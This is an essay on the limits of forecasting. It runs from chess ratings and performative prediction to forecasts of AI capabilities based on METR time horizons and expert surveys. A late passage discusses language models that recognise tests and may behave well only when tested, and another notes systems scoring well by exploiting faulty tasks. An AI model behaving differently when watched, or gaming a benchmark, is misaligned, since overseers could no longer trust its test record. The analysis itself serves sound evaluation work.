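Chess players have ratings, which Kahneman and Klein mention as a rare standardised measure of expertise. Arpad Elo devised the usual system, in which the difference between two ratings gives a forecast of the game:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

E is the expected score of a player who is rated d points above the opponent, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a 200-point lead, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a printed table, which the formula closely approximates, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. The table in the current regulations, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.76 for that lead.

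After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 20 for most established players below 2400. In this example, the stronger player gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. If she scores 76% on average, the gains and losses cancel out. If she scores less, her rating falls until the forecasts match her results.

An expected score of 0.76 doesn't have to mean a 76% chance of winning. A player who wins 60% of games, draws 32% and loses 8% has the same expected score. In a game without draws, however, E is the chance of winning, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of E(1 − E):

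| Rating lead | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.23 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.08 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.01 |

Giving every player a 50% chance would score 0.25, so knowing about a 200-point lead gives a skill of only 0.27. When the players are equal, even a perfectly calibrated forecast is no better than a coin toss. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated even when outcomes are uncertain. If a forecaster gives many players a 76% chance and nearly all of them win, the forecasts were too cautious.

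Chess has no dice, so the uncertainty comes from the players. A player may overlook a threat, run short of time or meet an opening she hasn't studied, and a forecaster can rarely predict any of this.

Real ratings are slightly miscalibrated. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared the ratings' forecasts with the results of 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. Players with a 240-point lead should have scored 80% but scored about 76%. He found that rating differences were generally about a fifth too large, so a player with a 200-point lead could expect to score about 72%, rather than the 76% forecast. In a game without draws, forecasting 76% when the true chance is 72% worsens the expected Brier score only from 0.202 to 0.203, so correcting the ratings would hardly make the games more predictable.

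### Skill, chance and the number of scoring events

When a game depends heavily on skill, the best players pull far ahead and ratings spread out, whereas nobody stays ahead for long in a game of pure luck. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) used the spread of ratings to compare games, applying a version of the Elo system to each.

Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) found that the standard deviation of players' ratings was over 170 points in chess but no more than 30 in poker and the German card game skat. By the Elo formula, a player rated one standard deviation above the opponent can expect to score about 73% in chess and at most 54% in poker. The researchers then replaced half of the chess results with coin flips to make a game that was half luck, and the standard deviation fell to 45. Poker was about as predictable as chess with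 75% of the results replaced by coin flips.

The spread of ratings also depends on who is playing. In a separate analysis of online poker, Lambrecht found a narrower spread at higher stakes, perhaps because weak players avoid those games. A narrow spread therefore doesn't prove that the rules leave much to chance. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses would have identical ratings, but their games would be easy to forecast because they would always draw.

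Games also differ in how much the players can see and how often somebody scores:

| Game | What players can't see | Main sources of luck | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The opponent's plans | Oversights, choice of opening | One result per game |
| Poker | Opponents' cards, cards to come | The deal | Every hand |
| Bridge | Some of the other players' cards | The deal | Every deal |
| Football (soccer) | The other team's tactics | Bounces, injuries, refereeing | A few goals |
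| Basketball | The other team's tactics | Bounces, injuries, refereeing | Dozens of baskets |

Luck tends to even out more when a game has more scoring events. Suppose the better team has a 55% chance of scoring each goal or basket, independently of the others. It will score most of the goals in a 3-goal game 57% of the time, and most of the baskets in a 101-basket game 84% of the time. Tennis players also contest many points in a match, which may help explain why Duersch and colleagues found a wide spread of ratings in tennis.

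Luck likewise evens out in poker as people play longer, so it is easier to forecast who will be ahead after a year than who will win tonight. After about 100 games, a player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent has roughly a 75% chance of having won more games. Duersch and colleagues also cite simulations in which a player from the top 1% needed about 1,500 hands to have the same chance of beating one from the bottom 1%.

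### Bridge players, bookmakers and betting odds

Mellers and colleagues cite studies by Keren (1987) and by Bruce and Johnson (2003) as evidence that bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are well calibrated. Both groups get helpful feedback. Bridge players commit to winning a certain number of tricks and find out within minutes whether they can. Bookmakers lose money if their odds are badly wrong.

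Anyone who wants to use a bookmaker's odds as a forecast must first remove the profit margin. Suppose a bookmaker pays 1.25 times the stake if one tennis player wins and 3.60 times if the other does. One divided by each number gives 80% and 28%, which add up to 108%. Dividing both by 1.08 gives about 74% and 26%. This assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly over the two players, which may not be true.

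Like share prices, betting odds usually reflect what is publicly known. If a team's best player is injured, people who hear the news bet against the team until the bookmaker adjusts the odds. A forecaster who learns of the injury later gains no advantage over the odds, even though the injury makes the team more likely to lose.

The odds just before a game are therefore a much harder benchmark than the base rate. Someone who picks the winner of 70% of tennis matches may be picking the favourite every time.

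### Who will win, what a person will play and what is best

Three questions about a chess game are easy to confuse: who will win, which move a player will make next and which move is best. Computer programs have been better than any human at finding good moves since about 2005. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this skill also makes them good at predicting which moves people will play.

The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and left out the opening moves and any made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time, matched the human player's move in 33% to 41% of cases, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The researchers then trained a neural network called Maia on human games, using the same general design as Leela. They trained each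 version on players of a particular level, and the versions matched 51% to 53% of the moves made by players near that level.

Because people try to play well, stronger engines predicted their moves better, but only up to a point. The strongest version of Leela predicted human moves much better than the weakest, which matched at most 26% of them. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted human moves about equally well despite clear differences in strength, and a version that searched to a depth of 1 did better than one that searched to a depth of 5. When the researchers let Maia search ahead before choosing a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

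The same design can predict human moves or play stronger chess, depending on the games it is trained on. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which learned from human games and predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 55.9% for the previous best model on the same test. When the researchers trained the design on Leela's games instead, it made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger.

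An accuracy of 57% is impressive when a player often has 20 or more legal moves, but the fairer benchmark is a strong chess program's accuracy of 40% to 46%. It is unclear how much further accuracy can rise. *Maia-2* (2024) puts the ceiling far below 100% because even the same player may choose a different move the second time a position comes up. On average, that model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely moves.

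Stronger chess players are generally easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% by those rated 2500 to 2800. Above 2800 the match rate fell to 58%, perhaps because there were few games at that level to learn from.

Some of the remaining error comes from leaving out information. The Maia models are given the board but not the clock times, and people play worse when they are short of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two almost identical versions of a model, only one of which received the clock times. Including them improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points overall and by 2.5 points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

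Including the clock made a larger difference to predictions of serious mistakes. In the positions with the least time left, people made such mistakes on 11.6% of moves. The model with the clock made them on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the first model's input to indicate that the players had plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0% on the same positions. Predicting a player's move can therefore require information that isn't on the board, even if the board shows everything needed to find the best move.

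The same distinction applies outside chess. Even after working out a government's best policy, an analyst can't forecast what the government will do without knowing how similar governments have behaved in similar situations, including under pressure.

### Opponents who adapt

Maia's task was easier than an opponent's in one respect, because the people in the recorded games couldn't react to its predictions. Suppose an opponent plays rock in half the rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors in a quarter each. A forecaster who always predicts rock will be right 50% of the time, and if she always plays paper, she will win twice as often as she loses. Once the opponent notices, he can play scissors and win every round until she changes her strategy.

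The opponent can also choose at random, with a one-third chance of each move. No forecaster can then be right more than a third of the time on average, however much data she has. The intrinsic limit on the accuracy of weather forecasts comes from how the atmosphere works, but in a game a player can lower the limit on purpose.

A good record against people who didn't know about the forecasts is therefore weak evidence of how well the forecasts will work once people find out. For example, chess sites can use models of human play to flag games that look too strong to be human. A cheat who knows this could use a similar model to avoid moves that a person would be unlikely to find.

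Players can also adapt to the rating formula. FIDE used to treat any lead of more than 400 points as exactly 400, so it never expected a player to score more than 92%, although Sonas had found that players with leads of 700 points or more typically scored at least 98%. A grandmaster with a K of 10 gained at least 0.8 points from every win, however weak the opponent. According to *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points in September 2025 from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800.

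FIDE removed the cap for the highest-rated players that October, and its chief executive said there would be "no more farming". The table now gives these players a 100% expected score when they lead by more than 735 points. But players rated 2600 to 2799 had scored only 96.5% in 199 earlier games against opponents below 2000. Sonas told Friedel that a player with a typical result over 13 such games would have gained about five rating points under the old rule and would lose about five under the new one. He expects this to discourage top players from entering open tournaments. If it does, there will be fewer games to show that the new forecast is too high.

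### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Such forecasts are called performative, and Perdomo and co-authors developed a mathematical theory of them for machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two possible results, in which the forecast either becomes inaccurate or makes itself come true.

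Forecasts of house prices can be self-fulfilling. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that price estimates from the property website Zillow directly affect sale prices. If a seller asks for the estimated price and a buyer accepts it as fair, the estimate will look accurate even if the house would otherwise have sold for less.

A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers respond to it. Suppose a road will have a 40-minute delay if nobody publishes a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by 0.6 minutes. If the forecaster announces 40 minutes, the delay will be only 16.

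The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made reliable economic forecasting impossible. But the forecaster can allow for the response. In the traffic example, the right forecast f satisfies

f = 40 − 0.6f

so f is 25. If the forecaster announces 25 minutes, the delay will be 25 minutes. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three scholars gave this kind of answer to Morgenstern and showed that such a forecast exists in principle, provided the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

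A forecast that stays correct after it is announced may not exist if people respond suddenly. Suppose all the drivers stay on the road if the forecast delay is 20 minutes or less, which causes a 40-minute delay, but most leave if the forecast is higher, which cuts the delay to 5 minutes. Every forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announced 20 minutes on four days out of nine and 21 minutes on the others, the average forecast would equal the average delay, but each day's forecast would still be wrong, so no driver could rely on it.

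*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, however the forecasts affect people. Forecasts count as accurate if a set of statistical tests can't tell them from the outcomes. The paper also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. For example, a bank might survive if a trusted forecaster said it was safe, but collapse if the forecaster said it would fail, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster couldn't choose between them on accuracy alone.

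### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Some forecasts are meant to be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict an illness so they can prevent it. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of a dangerous infection without treatment. Doctors treat all of them, which prevents three quarters of the infections, so 10 patients become ill instead of 40.

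Someone who looked only at the records would conclude that the model greatly exaggerated the danger. Its Brier score for these patients is 0.18, while a forecast of 10% for every patient, the observed rate, would have scored 0.09. Its skill score is therefore −1, even though every forecast was correct and 30 patients avoided an infection.

The mistake could become dangerous if the hospital retrained the model on these records without including the treatment. The model would predict a risk of only 10% for such patients. Doctors might then stop treating them, and the infection rate would return to 40%.

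A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving a separate probability for each course of action, such as a 40% risk without treatment and 10% with it. Doctors can check the 10% figure directly. To check the 40% figure, they need similar patients who went untreated, but withholding treatment may be unethical. Patients who refuse treatment are an imperfect substitute because they may differ from treated patients in ways that affect their risk.

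Forecasters can also use this problem as an excuse. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, they can claim that people listened. Checking that claim means asking what people did differently and whether it could have prevented the disaster. It also helps if the forecaster predicts something that the warning can't change. A flood warning may persuade people to leave, so the number of deaths is poor evidence of whether the warning was correct. But if the forecaster predicted that the river would rise to five metres, anyone can check that against the gauge.

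## Applying the checks to AI capabilities

For a long time, AI forecasters had nothing like a river gauge to check their forecasts against. Most of the forecasts were about machines with human-level abilities, which nobody had built or knew how to build, so forecasters never found out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined how far such forecasts could be trusted in *How We're Predicting AI*.

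### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with the features that Shanteau had linked to good and poor expert judgment, and expected poor forecasts. The only feature that clearly favoured the forecasters was that people expect some errors in this field. The worst problem was the lack of feedback.

They then examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, so many had to be badly wrong. About a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after they were made. Someone who predicted it "in 20 years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 was wrong at least twice. The data didn't support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

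Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, later traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column showing how each person reached their prediction, and counted every prediction marked "expert authority" as an expert's. That label could include non-experts who relied on experts, and it left out experts who gave reasons. Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

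Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. The share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups did differ, although the data were sparse. The difference doesn't show which group was most accurate, and people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to work on it. The correction removes one piece of evidence that expertise is useless here, but it doesn't show that expertise helps. The finding that predicted dates vary widely still holds, because it doesn't depend on the misread column.

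### What has changed since 2012

Several of Shanteau's features now favour people who forecast what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or so. The systems exist, and researchers test each new one on many separate tasks that a program can usually score. METR, a non-profit, publishes one of the best-known series of results. The log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added new systems 14 times between April 2025 and May 2026, about once a month, so a forecaster can learn from several outcomes a year.

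Other features haven't improved. The systems being judged change every few months, and experts disagree about what the tests measure. Anyone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive still gets no direct feedback until it arrives or the predicted date passes.

How well AI can be forecast therefore depends on the question. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a range of questions, from whether one system will handle one user's request to where the whole field will be in several years. It helps to apply the six checks separately to three targets: the trend in average performance, the date of a milestone, and one system's performance on one task.

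| Check | Trend in average performance | Date of a milestone | One system on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple benchmark | The past trend continues | Share of similar milestones met on time | Average success on similar tasks |
| What anyone can observe | Scores on current tests | Partial progress, but perhaps not the missing step | The task, the system and its earlier attempts |
| Past cases | A few dozen systems, many of them related | None for this milestone | As many attempts as we can pay for |
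| Feedback | Weeks or months | Often years, with disputes about wording | Minutes to days |
| Individual or group | Average over many tasks | Single event | Single attempt |
| Response to the forecast | Developers may train for the test | Companies or governments may speed up or slow down | Users may avoid tasks with a poor forecast |

The trend benefits from averaging, but less than the number of tasks suggests. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families of similar tasks, and a system that can do one member of a family can often do the others. METR allows for this by giving a family of 16 tasks the weight of four. The systems aren't independent either, because a few companies build most of them, often with similar methods.

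### One system on one task

An average success rate can hide large differences between individual tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One system's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so passengers can tell in advance when to take the wheel. Two others fail in patterns that are much harder to describe. All else being equal, the predictable systems are better.

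METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show how much a forecaster could gain by learning which tasks a system can do. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew which group each task was in could predict 100%, 0% or 50% and get a Brier score of about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

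Users can find out part of this by trying the task. If the system succeeds at the mixed tasks half the time, one success raises the chance of succeeding at the same task again from 50% to 83%. This feedback takes hours at most and is far better than anything available for earthquakes or elections, but it applies only while the task and the system stay the same. Another approach, from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, is to build a separate model that predicts when the main system will fail, so people can reject jobs the system is likely to get wrong.

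### Extrapolating the task time horizon

METR's main measure is the *task time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. To calculate it, METR has people and AI systems attempt the same software tasks and fits a curve to each system's results. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, the curve is equivalent to

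p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β reflects how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 320 minutes and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance on an 80-minute task, 50% on a 320-minute task and 20% on a task of about 21 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the time an AI system spends on them is usually several times shorter. The people timed are new to the project, so an employee who knows it well might finish much sooner.

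METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025. It also gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend begins. If the horizon starts at 320 minutes and doubles every D days, then after n days it is

320 × 2^(n/D) minutes

| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for early September 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
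|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours | 93 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 37 hours |
| 2019 | 197 days | 14 hours | 19 hours |

After a year, the forecast with the fastest growth is nearly five times the one with the slowest. All three November forecasts are above 16 hours, and METR calls measurements above that level unreliable with the tasks it used then, so its tests could not have shown which forecast was right.

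The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With the middle doubling time, those values grow to 20 and 84 hours after a year, a range almost as wide as the one in the table. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the starting value by 20% would change the November forecasts to 74, 30 and 15 hours, so the choice of trend matters more than the correction.

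Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, which allowed an early check. By then the three trends had reached roughly 9, 8 and 7 hours. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, above all three. But when METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

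METR published new results, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 110 days.

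METR plots each system at its release date, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. The three trends forecast 49, 24 and 14 hours for that date, so Astra's reading of 40 hours, a working week, is closest to the fastest trend. It is also close to the middle trend's forecast of 37 hours, but that forecast was for a later date. The slowest trend looks too slow on either date.

Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the tasks have changed. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If the new tasks had raised Astra's estimate by as much, 40 hours would correspond to 26 hours on the old tasks, and the middle trend would fit best. To choose between the trends, METR would need to measure Opus 4.5 and Astra on the same tasks, with enough long tasks to find the limits of both.

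### Forecasts that have come due

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 things, such as transcribe speech as well as a person or fold laundry. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023. He judged that the researchers had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and that ten had happened. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and considered the forecasts fairly good. If the researchers had forecast every wait to be 1.5 times as long, the score would have been 0.27, and if they had forecast every wait to be shorter by the same factor, it would have been 0.29.

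Forecasting the base rate of 31% (ten out of 32) for every milestone would also have scored 0.21, so the researchers' skill was only about 0.01. Levermore notes that his method penalises the researchers by rounding most of their probabilities down. But interpolating between the published figures gives a score of about 0.22, which is no better.

This comparison is harsh in one way, because nobody in 2016 knew that 31% of the milestones would come true. The researchers deserve credit for getting the total about right, but they were less successful at predicting which milestones would come first. Of the 24 that they gave a rounded chance of 10%, six happened. Much of their success at telling the milestones apart came from one question, about winning at poker, where they were confident and correct.

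The 32 milestones are also far from independent tests. AI did better than expected at producing text and code, and worse at games and robotics. Progress in language models probably accounts for five of the ten successes: answering factual questions, open-ended questions and questions with no known answer, writing Python code, and explaining a game. Levermore's judgments are biased towards "not yet", because the survey asked what was feasible and he could count only what companies had made public. A new check would be much more informative, since the researchers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years of the survey.

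The wording of the questions also affected the survey's results. Researchers gave a median of 10 years when asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song, but only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within 10 years. Dates from such surveys therefore depend partly on how the question is asked, and a forecaster who quotes only one version may be selecting the answer they prefer.

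Forecasts of METR's measure can be checked sooner. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed more than 100 hours. The figure reported in November was about 40 hours, which is at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess, although the year had not ended and the new tasks differ from those she had in mind.

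A single result above the level she gave a 20% chance can't show whether her first forecast was badly calibrated, since such results should occur one time in five. Her revision is more instructive, because she changed her forecast a great deal after a single reading whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She knew the estimate was noisy and had other reasons for the change, including examples of AI agents writing very large programs. But a forecaster who had ignored the reading and extended the trend since 2023 would have come closer to the November figure.

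Commentators disagree about whether AI is keeping pace with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the scenario with OpenAI's data on its own research work and finds that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), cites a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. TheZvi reads this as several months ahead of the scenario.

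Both could be right, because the length of task AI can finish and the speed at which a company improves its models are different quantities. The comparisons also use different companies, and in both cases the company decided what outsiders could see. Anthropic had some of METR's findings removed from the public version. Neither writer committed to a measure beforehand, so each could choose one that supported his view. The scenario's dates also depend on each other, so it is closer to one forecast than to dozens.

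The study at Anthropic showed that one forecast was fairly clearly too low. According to TheZvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up this kind of work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The top of his range barely reaches the bottom of METR's.

In most of these cases AI progressed faster than the forecaster had expected, but we have far too little evidence to estimate a correction to apply to every forecast. We have one survey, one scenario and a few personal forecasts, most of them about language models in the same few years. Badly wrong forecasts also attract more attention than roughly accurate ones, and Cotra's revised guess may have overestimated progress.

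### When tests stop showing what a system can do

Weather observations have generally improved over time, but measurements of AI can get worse as the systems get better. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that AI systems soon master each new test, a problem known as *saturation*. Researchers then replace it with a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, and nobody can forecast how future systems will score on tests that don't exist yet.

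METR's measure was meant to solve this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it ran short of hard tasks too. The January version had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can put an upper limit on a system's ability only if it includes tasks the system can't do. Without such tasks, he says, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

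Near the top of the scale, results depend heavily on how METR fits the curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, including the occasional failures, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%.

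Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that the tasks had run out only at the 50% success level and left plenty of room for measurement at 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low standard for work that has to be reliable. But the measurement problem remains at 80%, where METR found that the choice of curve could double a recent model's horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could decide the result.

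Faulty tasks are common. For its January update METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could easily score well without doing the work. Part of a system's measured progress can therefore come from corrections to the tasks or from exploiting their faults. In 2025 the leading systems had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range and their topics were public. A company could therefore have raised its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

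Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through the task. METR tried two harnesses on the same set of tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the first and 78 with the second, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3 times o3's with the first harness and 2.1 times with the second, though some of this change was noise, and on the newer tasks the choice of harness made almost no difference to o3. A forecast of a score should say which harness will be used, because a different one may change the score even if the forecaster has judged the model correctly.

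Some language models have remarked in their written reasoning that a task looked like a test. If a system behaves differently when this happens, its test record shows only how it behaves when tested. This matters most for safety, where testers look for rare bad behaviour. Suppose a system shows none in 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, the chance of bad behaviour per task is below about 0.3%, provided the tests are just like ordinary use. If the system recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them and behaved well for that reason, the tests set no limit on how often it behaves badly in ordinary use.

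Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the system can recognise those too. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work or check records of real use, much as researchers let wild monkeys get used to people or watch them from a distance. Unlike these researchers, AI developers use their results to decide how to train the next system, which may teach it what tests look like.

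### Whether trends make AI forecastable

The best argument for forecasting AI from trends is that METR's trend has held for years. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. Armstrong and Sotala give a reason to expect this regularity. They distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a great deal of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Grind tends to be predictable because it averages over the efforts of many people. Their example is Moore's law, the long, regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip.

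Steady doubling also reduces the effect of large measurement errors on forecast dates. If all of METR's horizons are twice too long, each level arrives one doubling later, or about four months on the middle trend. Disagreement about the doubling time also has a limited effect. The three trends reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about February 2027, August 2027 and July 2028. That 17-month range is narrow compared with the 50-year gaps that Armstrong and Sotala found.

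One weakness of this argument is that several curves fit the same points, as the title *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* indicates. METR has seen no slowdown, so it rejects a curve that levels off. But it also notes that growth that will later level off looks almost the same as steady doubling in its early stages. A good fit up to now is therefore weak evidence about when the trend will end. It supports a forecast one or two doublings ahead much better than one ten doublings ahead.

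A trend in one kind of task may also be weak evidence about others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

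METR's November tests support this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests that models designed to be useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We can't tell from one round of results how quickly these weaknesses will shrink. If METR repeats the tests, forecasters will be able to track progress in judgment as well as in coding.

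*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale like temperature's, on which a rise from 10 °C to 11 °C is the same size as a rise from 20 °C to 21 °C. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks and from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks are both one doubling, but nothing in the data shows that they are equal improvements. The objection defeats the claim that AI in general is improving exponentially, but it doesn't affect a forecast about hours on a specified set of tasks, which can be checked. It is a mistake to rely on the broad claim after testing only the narrow forecast.

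Even the narrow measure is in doubt for long tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour programming task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person a month usually splits into smaller pieces. If AI agents can divide a year of work into pieces they can already do, the horizon could jump from weeks to years even if progress on the individual pieces stays on the same trend. That jump won't happen if dividing the work well is itself the hard part.

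### Whether milestones are events without precedent

Some AI milestones have no past cases to count, like a magnitude 9 earthquake on a fault with no record of one. Armstrong and Sotala argue that insight is especially hard to predict. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, even though they know what a proof must show. For human-level AI, nobody even knew which insights were missing, or whether any were. On this view, a steady trend in test scores doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive, since scores could keep rising without anyone finding a necessary insight.

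Few milestones are entirely new. The 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 things AI had not yet done, and they predicted quite well how many AI would do within about six years. Forecasters can use such lists as a reference class by checking what share of comparable milestones AI reached by the dates experts gave. They can also break a large milestone into parts and test some of them now, as METR has begun to do with research judgment.

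This reply works better for some milestones than for others. Folding laundry and transcribing speech are separate, well-defined tasks that resemble many others. Human-level AI combines all such tasks and perhaps something more, and answers about it in the same survey varied widely with the wording of the question. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. Success in forecasting small milestones is a reason to trust forecasts of other small ones, but Levermore found no evidence on whether it carries over to the long-range forecasts.

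Forecasters can still give a probability for a milestone that has never happened. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research without people by the end of the year. She later doubted the figure, but returned to it after the result for Opus 4.6. She could point to weaknesses in research judgment and creativity, but not to a trend that ruled the milestone out. If the year ends without it, that will barely show whether 10% was a better forecast than 1%, because the outcome is only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% forecast.

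## Applying the checks to the effects of AI

Someone who knew exactly when AI would be able to do a job still couldn't predict what would happen to the people who do it now. Test scores describe the AI system and are usually available within weeks, but AI's effects are harder to measure because they are the difference between what happens with AI and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

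### The missing comparison

Not knowing what would have happened without AI matters most when the effect is small and many other things are changing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for several million US workers and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. In the most exposed fifth, employment grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026. If it would have grown by 6% without AI, then AI reduced growth by about two percentage points, but if it would have grown by 3%, AI added about one point. Observed employment is the same in both cases, so any error in the estimate of growth without AI becomes an error in the estimated effect.

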